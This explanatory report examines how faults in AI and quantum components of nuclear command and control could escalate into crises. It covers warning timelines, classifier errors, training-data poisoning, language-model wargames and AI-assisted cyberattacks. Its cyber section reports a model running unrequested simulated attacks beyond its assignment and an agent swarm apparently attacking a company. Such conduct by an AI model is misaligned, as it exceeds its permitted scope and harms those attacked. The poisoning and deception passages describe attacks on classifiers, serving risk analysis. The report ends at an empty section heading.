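# How faults in AI and quantum technologies could lead to nuclear crises through command and control

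## Nuclear command and control and the three levels of risk

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, inform its leaders and carry their orders to its forces. The American system took shape during the Cold War, and many of its parts are only now moving from analogue to digital technology. Planners therefore have to decide what artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technologies should do in it, and work out what would happen if one of these devices went wrong. The fear is that a device will give a wrong output, the officers who rely on it will act on the error, and a rival state will read their actions as preparation for war. Parts of this sequence have occurred with older equipment. No publicly known crisis has started from a fault in an AI or quantum device, so work on the subject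 is largely hypothetical.

This section begins with the American system because so much about it is public. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists five jobs that they do together: detecting and describing an attack, planning nuclear operations, connecting the president to advisers, passing on the president's orders, and managing the forces. They must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These two requirements conflict, because nearly every check that guards against a wrongful launch also delays a rightful one.

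### From the satellite to the president and back

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, estimated minute by minute what would happen if Russia fired a land-based missile at the United States. About one minute after launch, an American satellite detects the heat of the rocket's exhaust. The data go at once to warning teams at several sites, including NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. By the fourth minute, the teams must report their confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat as none, medium or high, and a medium rating is enough for a call to the president.

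| Minutes after launch | Step in Blair's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellite detects the missile's exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
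| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon war room checks the president's identity |
| 18–20 | The war room writes and transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

While the data travel up, officials meet by telephone and video in a series of conferences. According to Hays, they assess the warning in the early conferences, coordinate a response in later ones as the evidence grows stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in the last. They can stop the process at any conference, as they did in 1979, when a training tape at NORAD set off a false warning.

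The launch order sent to crews is about half the length of a tweet, by Blair's estimate. It contains the chosen option, the time of launch, the codes that unlock the weapons and the codes that prove the message is genuine. The war room sends it by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater and so reaches submerged submarines. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together at each critical step. This path can also fail. Blair writes that he knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

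Blair estimates that the president would have up to seven minutes to decide, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows "at best 2-3 minutes" out of the same half hour. The sources agree more closely on how long the steps after the decision would take. A declassified 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put American missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential order. An article in War on the Rocks gives five minutes as the shortest launch sequence, which leaves 25 for everything else. None of these figures comes from an observed attack, and the gap between two minutes and seven shows how imprecisely outsiders know the president's decision time, the most important interval in the system. Hays puts the whole warning time at only minutes for missiles fired from submarines near the coast and for regional attacks.

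The table also shows that the time pressure comes from the silos, because the enemy knows where they are. Submarines at sea can fire after the first warheads have landed, and Blair estimates that bombers do not release their weapons for eight to twelve hours. Britain keeps its entire nuclear force on submarines, and *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) cites the view that this avoids a good deal of complexity in command and control. The American timeline therefore does not apply to every nuclear state, and a Russian or Chinese officer may have more or less time.

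### Two kinds of sensor

"Dual phenomenology" is the military term for requiring evidence from two different physical effects. Satellites detect infrared radiation from a missile's hot exhaust, and radars detect radio waves reflected by an object in flight. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared detector, but it produces no radar echo along a warhead's path. Radar can also pick up an echo from the moon, which has no plume. Under a Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute has analysed, the two kinds of evidence together determine how serious a threat officers report when satellites detect a possible missile.

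Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree makes false alarms much rarer if their errors are independent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each kind wrongly indicates an attack on one day in a thousand. Both will then be wrong on the same day only once in a million days. But if both streams of data pass through the same software, and it corrupts both on one day in ten thousand, joint errors become about a hundred times more common, although neither sensor has become noticeably worse. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several safeguards at once.

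This matters for AI because one of its proposed uses is to merge data from many sensors. Hays expects real gains from merging, since AI could combine data from radars and satellites of different makes into one picture, reduce false alarms and, by making the warning clearer, give leaders more time to confer. He also insists that merging must preserve the separate indications from independent sensors. A reviewer can check whether a given design does so.

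Timing weakens the double check because the radars report later than the satellites. In Blair's sequence, the satellites are the only source of warning from the first minute to at least the tenth, and the president is called and briefed on options during that time. Hays suggests that indications from the present infrared satellites might be enough by themselves to wake the president. If the radars report only at minute 15, two minutes remain for deliberation. The second sensor therefore protects the final decision much better than the earlier steps, and a warning that proves false at minute 12 may already have set commanders and aircraft moving.

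### False alarms, missed attacks and the pressure to fire

A warning system can fail by raising a false alarm, which reports an attack when there is none, or by missing a real attack. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight. Radar coverage is also weaker to the south, where the United States has closed two sites, in Texas and Georgia, that were used to detect missiles from that direction.

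At worst, a false alarm could lead to what the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) calls a "misinformed nuclear war", in which leaders act on erroneous information or faulty analysis. Its example is a launch on false warning.

Such a launch is possible because of a policy option called launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads destroy them. According to the War on the Rocks article, the United States adopted this option in 1979. Hays uses the term differently, for a launch after the first explosions, and calls the earlier launch "launch on tactical warning". He adds that the United States keeps its rivals uncertain about which it would choose, and that it might also wait until the whole attack is over. Blair's timetable therefore describes a capability that a president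 might not use.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It depends on beliefs as much as on weapons. A government that expects its missiles and its means of command to survive an attack can wait for better information after an ambiguous warning. If it doubts that they would survive, waiting looks dangerous and becomes harder to do. A device that makes one side doubt that it could retaliate can therefore damage crisis stability even if it never produces a false alarm.

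### Classifiers, language models and qubits

Most AI in use today is machine learning, in which engineers shape a program's behaviour by exposing it to data instead of writing out every rule. A classifier is a machine-learning program that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers show it thousands of labelled examples, such as heat traces marked "missile" or "gas flare", and adjust its internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. It then computes a score for each new trace, and the surrounding software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real launches but also produces more false alarms. If the scores of missiles and other heat sources overlap, no threshold can prevent both missed launches and false alarms, so somebody has to choose which error to risk more often.

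A large language model is trained to predict the next word fragment across an enormous body of writing. To answer a question, it computes which fragments are likely to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This can produce a good summary of forty intelligence reports, but it can also produce a fluent summary that includes a nonexistent report, an error known as a hallucination. The basic procedure does not check the text against facts, and false sentences read as smoothly as true ones.

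It is hard to establish how much of this is already inside nuclear systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Yet in March 2025 the head of Strategic Command told the US Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and he spoke of opportunities to bring it into the architecture of nuclear systems, with humans keeping the authority. The two statements are consistent only if "directly" is read narrowly. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worries more about indirect routes. An analyst may use a language model for a report on something else, the report may feed into a second assessment, and the people advising a president may never learn that AI was involved.

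An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, each of which can be in a blend of the two, written as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring a qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and these probabilities add up to one. Fully describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers like α and β, but measuring them yields only *n* ordinary bits. A quantum computer is useful when a programmer can make the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement.

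Programmers know how to do this only for certain problems, including those that much of today's encryption depends on. Bianco and Paul write that quantum computers might run 100 trillion times faster than conventional supercomputers. They offer no support for the number, and it is misleading as a statement about computers in general.

Quantum technology includes three fields: computing, sensing and communication. Quantum sensing relies on atoms and similar small systems that are extremely easy to disturb. This sensitivity is a problem in a computer, but it makes possible very precise clocks and detectors of small changes in gravity, magnetism or rotation, which could help a submarine navigate without satellites. Quantum communication sends information in quantum states, usually those of single particles of light, so that an eavesdropper disturbs the signal and may reveal the intrusion. A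 faulty clock, a computer that breaks codes and a noisy optical link are different problems for a nuclear command system, although the phrase "quantum risk" tends to group them together.

Some quantum technologies are also expected to mature later than AI. In *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) expected machine learning to matter for nuclear decisions between 2025 and 2030. They expected some forms of quantum sensing, and quantum computers that can solve problems ordinary computers cannot, to still be at an early stage in 2030.

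### The European Leadership Network's three levels

Bianco and Paul wrote their report for the European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders that works on security policy. Their framework looks five to ten years ahead and sorts risks to NC3 into three levels. It covers the risks from six technologies: AI, quantum technologies, drones and other autonomous systems, anti-satellite weapons, cyber operations, and deepfakes (fabricated images, sound or text that pass for real).

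Technology-inherent risks come from the design or limits of the technology. The framework lists three. Malfunction means a device gives a wrong output, perhaps with high confidence. Cyber-attack covers theft of data, manipulation and shutdown. Computing constraints mean that drones, satellites and vehicles lack the processing power to do their work under battlefield conditions.

Operational risks come from how people use and manage the technology, and they fall into five categories. The first covers two opposite problems: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the trust gap, the rejection of a correct output because the user cannot verify it. The second, information uncertainty, arises when operators cannot tell genuine material from fabricated material. The third, difficulty of attribution, arises when they cannot tell a real threat from a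 third party's deception. The fourth is overreliance, which erodes skills until staff can no longer cope when the system stops, and the fifth is lack of training. A shorter companion document, the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)*, combines uncertainty and attribution and so lists four categories.

Strategic risks threaten stability, security or the balance of power between states. The seven entries are a mixed lot:

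- erosion of trust between states
- decision-makers' lack of understanding of the technology
- geopolitical competition that drives states to deploy devices before they have tested them
- proliferation through private companies
- private companies' control over technology that states depend on
- growing autonomy in nuclear systems, which could undermine deterrence
- loss of situational awareness, which could undermine crisis stability

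Bianco and Paul write that technology-inherent risks can lead to operational risks, which may grow into strategic ones. They keep the levels separate so that each can have its own measures, from technical testing to public pledges by governments.

The framework asserts that connection, which is the chain of events described at the start of this section, but does not demonstrate it. Its list of risks came from expert workshops, and it includes no experiment, simulation or case in which a fault passed through all three levels. The closest example is the entry on erosion of trust, in which malfunctions and hacking leave operators unsure what is genuine, and states then grow more suspicious of one another. That last step is plausible, but the entry gives no evidence for it. Workshops like these are good for identifying possible failures but poor for estimating how often they would happen.

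The entries also fit the three-step order less neatly than the summary suggests. Geopolitical competition works in the opposite direction, because rivalry between states leads to hasty deployment, which leads to malfunction. A failure of early warning appears twice, at the technical level under malfunction and at the strategic level under situational awareness. The term "hallucination" is used for both AI and quantum systems, but it describes a language model well and a drifting quantum clock hardly at all. The classification is still useful, but a reviewer should treat the levels as places to look for risks and establish each link separately.

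Durkalec and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argue that the same combination of technologies might push leaders towards nuclear use in one situation and encourage restraint in another. They also think that politics, emotion and military circumstances may outweigh technology in many cases, a point that Bianco and Paul accept.

### A state's own fault and a rival's device

The framework groups malfunctions with cyber-attacks, but the two differ in a way that matters for any remedy. If a state's own classifier mistakes a gas flare for a missile, the fault lies in equipment that the state bought and can test and switch off. Nobody intended the error, though officers may well suspect during a crisis that somebody did.

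Shanahan regards a rival's use of AI to track submarines or mobile missile launchers as especially destabilising, because a state counts on those forces to survive a first strike. The pressure to fire early would rise because the rival's technology works, so inspecting the state's own warning system would not reveal the problem. A rival's quantum computer that could read military messages would pose the same kind of risk.

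Deception of a sensor or a model falls between the two. A rival deliberately exploits a weakness in the state's own equipment, so testing at home and giving the rival a reason to hold back both help. The classification also affects how officers respond. Officers who mistake a malfunction for an attack may retaliate against a country that did nothing, while those who mistake an attack for a malfunction leave an intruder in the system.

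### The order of a review

A reviewer checking a nuclear command system for these dangers can start with faults in the device, then examine their effects on operators, and then consider foreign reactions. This order saves work because the reviewer does not need to study foreign reactions to a fault that does not change what an operator sees or does.

1. **List the components.** The reviewer records every AI or quantum device in the system, and also those in neighbouring intelligence and conventional networks whose output reaches nuclear decision-makers. Shanahan's indirect routes make this step longer than it sounds: the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems.
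2. **List the faults.** For each component the reviewer asks how it could give a wrong output, a late one or none, whether anyone would notice, and which other safeguards the same fault would affect. Threats from a rival's devices go on a separate list.
3. **Trace the operators.** The reviewer establishes who receives the faulty output, what they can check it against, how many minutes they have, and what they would do if they believed it or wrongly dismissed it.
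4. **Trace the rival.** Some of the operators' actions are visible from outside. The reviewer asks which ones, and how a government that knows nothing of the fault would interpret them in calm times and in a crisis.
5. **Estimate the risk.** Each link has a probability that depends on the links before it, and for several of them the honest estimate will be a wide range.
6. **Choose the measures.** The reviewer looks for the point where the chain is cheapest and surest to break, whether in the device, in the operators' procedures or in an arrangement with the rival, and checks that the remedy for false alarms does not produce missed attacks.

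## Checking AI components for faults

A reviewer inside a government can ask which programs run in its nuclear command system, but everyone else has to work this out from press releases, contract notices and interviews. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each country integrates AI into its military is a "well-kept secret". Public information therefore covers only the programs that governments and contractors have chosen to mention, and many of those are still plans.

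### Fielded systems, trials and requests

Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) write in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that the United States and other countries have used various AI techniques in NC3 since the Cold War. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated software to detect and track possible launches, and that people then interpret the results. In September 2025, a Space Force squadron in Colorado accepted new ground software for processing missile-warning data, which Space Operations Command expects to make warnings faster and more accurate. That software is in service, but it may not use machine learning, so a reviewer would have to ask whether it does.

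The best-documented machine-learning project in missile warning is designed to remove false tracks. A track is a series of detections that software has joined into the path of one moving object, and it is false if there was no missile. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false ones for every real one, or about five real events a month. The program scores each track on dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, its developers found they could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. The Space Force planned to accept the program for operations in early 2025. In November 2026, Agahi still described its benefits as conditional on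 success, and it is not publicly clear whether operators use it.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies to propose a broader tool, the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), it would merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. It would send alerts with confidence scores to human reviewers or automated workflows, and would pass data directly to command software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that companies are to demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, and that a successful prototype may lead to a production contract without another competition. Proposals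 were due on 24 September, so the tool is still only a request. Military Times presents it as a tool for missile defence, but an up-to-date picture of missile threats would also interest a nuclear warning team.

Scharre and Depp, two analysts interviewed by War on the Rocks in 2026, think nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's AI plans, though they mention continuing work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Most of the AI effort goes into intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. The Pentagon used AI for analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

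Evidence about other states is thinner. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe a growing Chinese network of warning satellites and radars but find no direct association between AI and that effort. They report that several nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, which does not show that any has installed it. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to adopt AI of its own. The Indian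 missile should still be listed separately in the inventory, because it is a conventional weapon and its software plays no part in India's nuclear command.

Several of the programs above affect, or could affect, what leaders believe, but the reviewer would leave out every one of the items above by listing only programs that could order or release a nuclear weapon. If the false-track program wrongly removed a real missile's track, the warning team would not see it, would report no threat and would not call the president, even with no fault in the launch controls. An error in the Defense Innovation Unit's tool could instead show the same team a nonexistent missile with a high confidence score.

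Chris McGuire, the other former official in the ChinaTalk interview, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He wants AI everywhere in the system except in the decision to use the weapons, and especially in early warning. Even someone who accepts his policy can conclude that the inventory has to be long. The 2022 American pledge to keep a human in the loop covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decision, as well as those that carry it out. In early 2024 C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, cited a government count of more than 685 AI projects in the Department of Defense. Most have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but somebody has to identify the ones that do.

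### How a wrong output arises

**Unfamiliar inputs.** Northrop Grumman, the contractor writing the false-track program, trains it on real data and uses profiles of known missiles based on speed, shape and altitude. John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET that engineers must add foreign weapons to the training scenarios as other countries modify them or introduce new ones. The classifier computes a score even for a missile they have not yet added, because its arithmetic can be applied to numbers far outside the range of the training examples. A missile whose engine burns for an unusually short time may therefore get the same score as a gas flare, without triggering an error message.

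The surroundings can change as well as the missiles. Stengel says that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so an unchanged classifier can perform worse with a better satellite. Engineers can add a separate check that measures how far an input lies from the training examples and warns the operator when the distance is large. That check also needs a threshold, and a strict one will flag many harmless inputs that are merely new.

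**Misplaced confidence.** A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers. Of 1,000 alerts marked 90% certain, about 900 should be right. If only 700 are right, the program may still be useful, but an officer who takes the score literally will expect 100 errors and get 300. Training often causes overconfidence because it pushes the score for the right label towards 100%, and may keep doing so long after the program's labels are correct. Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with results on fresh data, but the correction is valid only in conditions like those in which they collected the data, and a nuclear attack would not resemble them. Calibration matters for the Defense Innovation Unit's project because its alerts are to carry confidence scores, and American warning teams must state their own confidence within minutes of a launch.

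An adversary can deliberately deceive a classifier by arranging a scene, or altering the data describing it, so that the classifier's score crosses the threshold. Decoys have long deceived radar operators in a similar way. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because a classifier may rely on features that mean nothing to a person, so an input that looks ordinary to an analyst can still get the wrong label. Ordinary testing gives little protection, because a low error rate on randomly chosen inputs does not predict the error rate on inputs an opponent has selected to cause errors.

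Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data can skew a decision-support system's outputs, and that the system's opacity makes the damage hard to see. If someone mislabels a small group of examples that share an unusual feature, a classifier trained on them may learn to give the wrong answer whenever that feature appears. It will pass most tests, because the feature is rare in the test data too. An attacker might also interfere with the live data. Wehsener and colleagues add that a state which suspects tampering may become unable to decide anything, so an attacker could gain from the suspicion alone.

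Data can also be bad without an attacker. Agahi discusses reliance on AI assessments without proper checks on the underlying intelligence, and brings up the 28 February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. Her example concerns the whole targeting process, in which stale data, a bad model and hurried checking are hard to tell apart.

**Invented statements.** A language model's invented statements are most dangerous when they travel by the indirect routes that worry Shanahan, because they can seem to be confirmed along the way. Suppose a model's summary of intercepted messages includes an order to disperse missiles that appears in none of them. One analyst cites the summary in a report, and another finds the order in both documents and counts two sources. Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a specialised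 model on, which pushes developers towards general language models. How often such models invent facts in classified staff work is unknown outside government.

**Too little computing power.** The Defense Innovation Unit wants results on the screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The normal flow is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes, or roughly 170 to 250 times as much. An attack with many missiles would produce such a burst. Suppose a field computer can process one gigabyte a minute (an invented figure) and five arrive within one minute. The last of the data would be processed four minutes late. By then, on Blair's timetable for an American warning, the teams should already have reported their confidence. Engineers can avoid the delay by discarding data or running a smaller model, but either may reduce accuracy when it matters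 most.

### Language models in simulated crises

No recordings of a nuclear war exist to test language models on, so researchers test them in wargames. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues gave models control of invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases a game ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

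In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

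At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%.

Some of the violence comes from the game's rules. The side that takes the more forceful action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A player that keeps to moderate actions while its rival escalates will usually lose. Nuclear combat wears down the forces on both sides, but electorates, fragile alliances and dead populations play no part unless a model's text mentions them. The 95% figure is therefore a result about these models under these rules, not a forecast.

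The change in GPT-5.2 is harder to dismiss, since the same scoring applied with and without a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. The forecasts were fairly accurate in the open-ended games but badly wrong near deadlines. In one game, Claude described its position as "commanding" a turn before the end and forecast at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Anyone who had judged the reliability of Claude's forecasts from the open-ended games would have trusted them too much in games with deadlines.

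Payne also programmed accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had selected a less severe action and an accident escalated it. In the third, Gemini selected all-out nuclear war deliberately. Of these simulations, this game comes closest to representing a technical fault that a rival sees as an attack, although Payne invented the accident rate.

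Other researchers have used simpler tests to isolate one influence at a time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same nine-round history of a game between two fictional countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons, and varies the language of the prompt. Some models recommend a launch far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. The launch rate itself means little, because launching is the optimal move in the game: it eliminates the opponent and ends play. The difference between languages is more useful because changing the language should not change strategic advice.

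*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

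In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Recommendations of actual use stayed below 2% for every model, a much less escalatory result than Payne's. Across all the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. That gap may reflect real differences between the states' doctrines rather than an error.

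The repeated runs matter more to a reviewer. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation was deliberate, because the researchers left on the randomness in the models' word choice and shuffled the order of the options each time, although the order seems to have had little effect. A military user could get steadier answers by reducing the randomness, but they would not necessarily be better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

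These experiments cannot show how a military system would behave. They tested commercial models without classified information or the software, documents and staff of a real headquarters. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with no option to ask for more information, and had no human answers for comparison. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive, but the game had no nuclear options. Payne's models played leaders, a role nobody is known to be proposing for them. The experiments still justify some inexpensive tests of any language model on the inventory. The reviewer can ask the model the same question several times, shorten the deadline or change the language, and see whether the advice changes.

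### How many trials are enough

A contractor may report that a program went through a long test without a single false alarm. How much that proves depends on the number of trials. Let *p* be the true probability of a false alarm in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To find the largest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05:

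e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a component completes n trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 such trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error. If one false alarm occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

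How strict a rate of 1 in 10,000 is depends on what counts as a trial. If each track is a trial, the Space Force's 6,500 tracks a month come to 78,000 a year, and that rate would allow nearly eight errors a year. Such an error would still have to get past people and other sensors to reach the president. But to show that the program errs less than once in ten years, testers would need about thirty years of error-free data at the present volume.

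Missed attacks are far harder to test for than false alarms because real events are rare. At 6,500 tracks a month, nearly all of them false, the Space Force can collect 30,000 false tracks in less than five months. Collecting 30,000 real ones, at about five a month, would take some 460 years. The proof-of-concept study used 100,000 tracks, but if real events were as rare among them as they are in daily operations, only about 83 were real. Finding no misses among 83 gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the miss rate, so the program could still be missing one real event in 28. The developers may well have added extra real events, which would tighten the bound, but the total number of tracks doesn't show how many were real.

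The formula also assumes that each track is an independent trial, but tracks arrive in clusters. A hundred reflections from one bank of cloud, recorded by one satellite on one afternoon, are nearly the same trial repeated. If tracks come in groups of 100 and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction for clustering makes 30,000 tracks worth only about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 900. Earlier results also apply only in part after retraining, because engineers produce a somewhat different program each time they add a new missile to the training data.

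Engineers can supplement records of real events with simulations, some of which are very good. They understand rocket exhausts and orbital mechanics well enough to simulate thousands of launches from different places and at different angles, and they can insert these into real recordings of cloud and sunlight. They can also simulate hundreds of missiles at once, switch off a satellite halfway through, or flood the processor with data. Such tests are excellent at finding faults, and they are the only tests available for a large attack.

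Simulated attacks are much better at exposing faults than at proving that a fault is rare. Thirty thousand simulated successes establish an error rate only for the conditions the simulator's designers included. If the same simulator supplied the training data, the program may have learned the simulator's simplifications and will score better on the test as a result. Designers cannot simulate a weapon they have not heard of, or sample an enemy's deceptions in the right proportions. Demonstrations in an unclassified environment, like those the Defense Innovation Unit has requested, are even less like operational conditions. Simulated attacks can fairly be used to reject bad programs and compare good ones, with the few real launches serving as a check on the simulator.

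### The case for AI in warning

None of this shows that the present arrangement is better, because the people who now check thousands of false tracks a month make mistakes too. An imperfect classifier that removed 80% of the false tracks would leave about 1,300 a month. Operators would then see roughly 240 false tracks for every real one instead of 1,200, and would have more time to look at each. How much an officer should trust an alarm when real attacks are so rare is a separate calculation, but having fewer false tracks helps however it is done.

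Agahi describes two further uses. A program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles to help an officer judge whether a warning is credible. It could also look for unusual patterns in the sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. She considers this especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. The method is straightforward in principle. The program learns how a working sensor's readings normally vary, over time and relative to neighbouring sensors, and flags departures that suggest a failing component.

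An attack would also produce unusual readings, so a program that treats such readings as signs of a broken sensor could mistake the first minutes of a real attack for equipment failure. Designers can reduce this risk by having the program check the sensor's own temperature, voltage and response to a known test signal, as well as what it detects on the ground. The program can also compare two satellites of different design, which are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same moment. If it diagnoses a fault, the original warning stays on the screen and the officer has a reason to look again.

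The same distinction applies to false tracks, and public descriptions of how the program would handle them differ. Sodders writes of reducing the number of false events that operators see. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the program would mark a doubtful track as unlikely to be a missile and still show it to the operator, who would decide. If the software hides a real missile's track by mistake, the attack is missed and nobody has a chance to catch the error. If it only marks the track, the operator saves less time but can overrule the software, provided that automation bias has not set in. Marking is much easier to defend than hiding because there are so few real launches to test on. A cautious compromise would hide only the types of track that overwhelming evidence shows to be false and keep the rest visible at low priority.

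The technical case for AI is therefore strong for sorting and for checking equipment, where mistakes are frequent enough to count and people can correct them. It is weaker for recognising a new kind of attack. Agahi argues that software may detect a launch reliably and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

### AI-assisted attacks on the network

AI can also threaten a command system from outside by helping someone break into it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls "Critical". In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), it completed an unrequested simulated attack on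 targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a swarm of its agents probably carried out a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July.

Success in laboratory tests is not direct evidence that such a model could break into NC3, because the conditions differ. Test networks generally run widely used software whose weaknesses are publicly documented, and an agent can fail there many times without consequence. Much American nuclear equipment is old, specialised and partly analogue, and an attacker cannot easily get a copy to practise on. Orders travel by several routes at once, so breaking one link does not stop them. The target might also mistake a clumsy attempt for the start of a war, a risk that no test includes.

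Isolation may not keep attackers out. Wehsener and colleagues recall that the Stuxnet attack, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges even though their control network had no connection to the internet. They also describe contractors as a target, citing the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020. Laboratory results are most relevant to contractors, because their office networks resemble test networks much more than a missile base's networks do. Contractors' software may later end up inside the base, and modernisation will bring in more of it. Wehsener and colleagues think that even the managers of NC3 should probably assume that an intruder is already inside.

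Defenders can use the same technology to find weaknesses first and to spot an intruder's traffic, which helps explain the continuing work that Scharre and Depp mention. Defensive AI should also be on the reviewer's list of components, because it can mistake genuine traffic for an attack and disconnect a computer. That would interrupt the link just as an intruder would, and in a crisis the officers at either end might not know which had happened.

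## Checking quantum components and quantum threats

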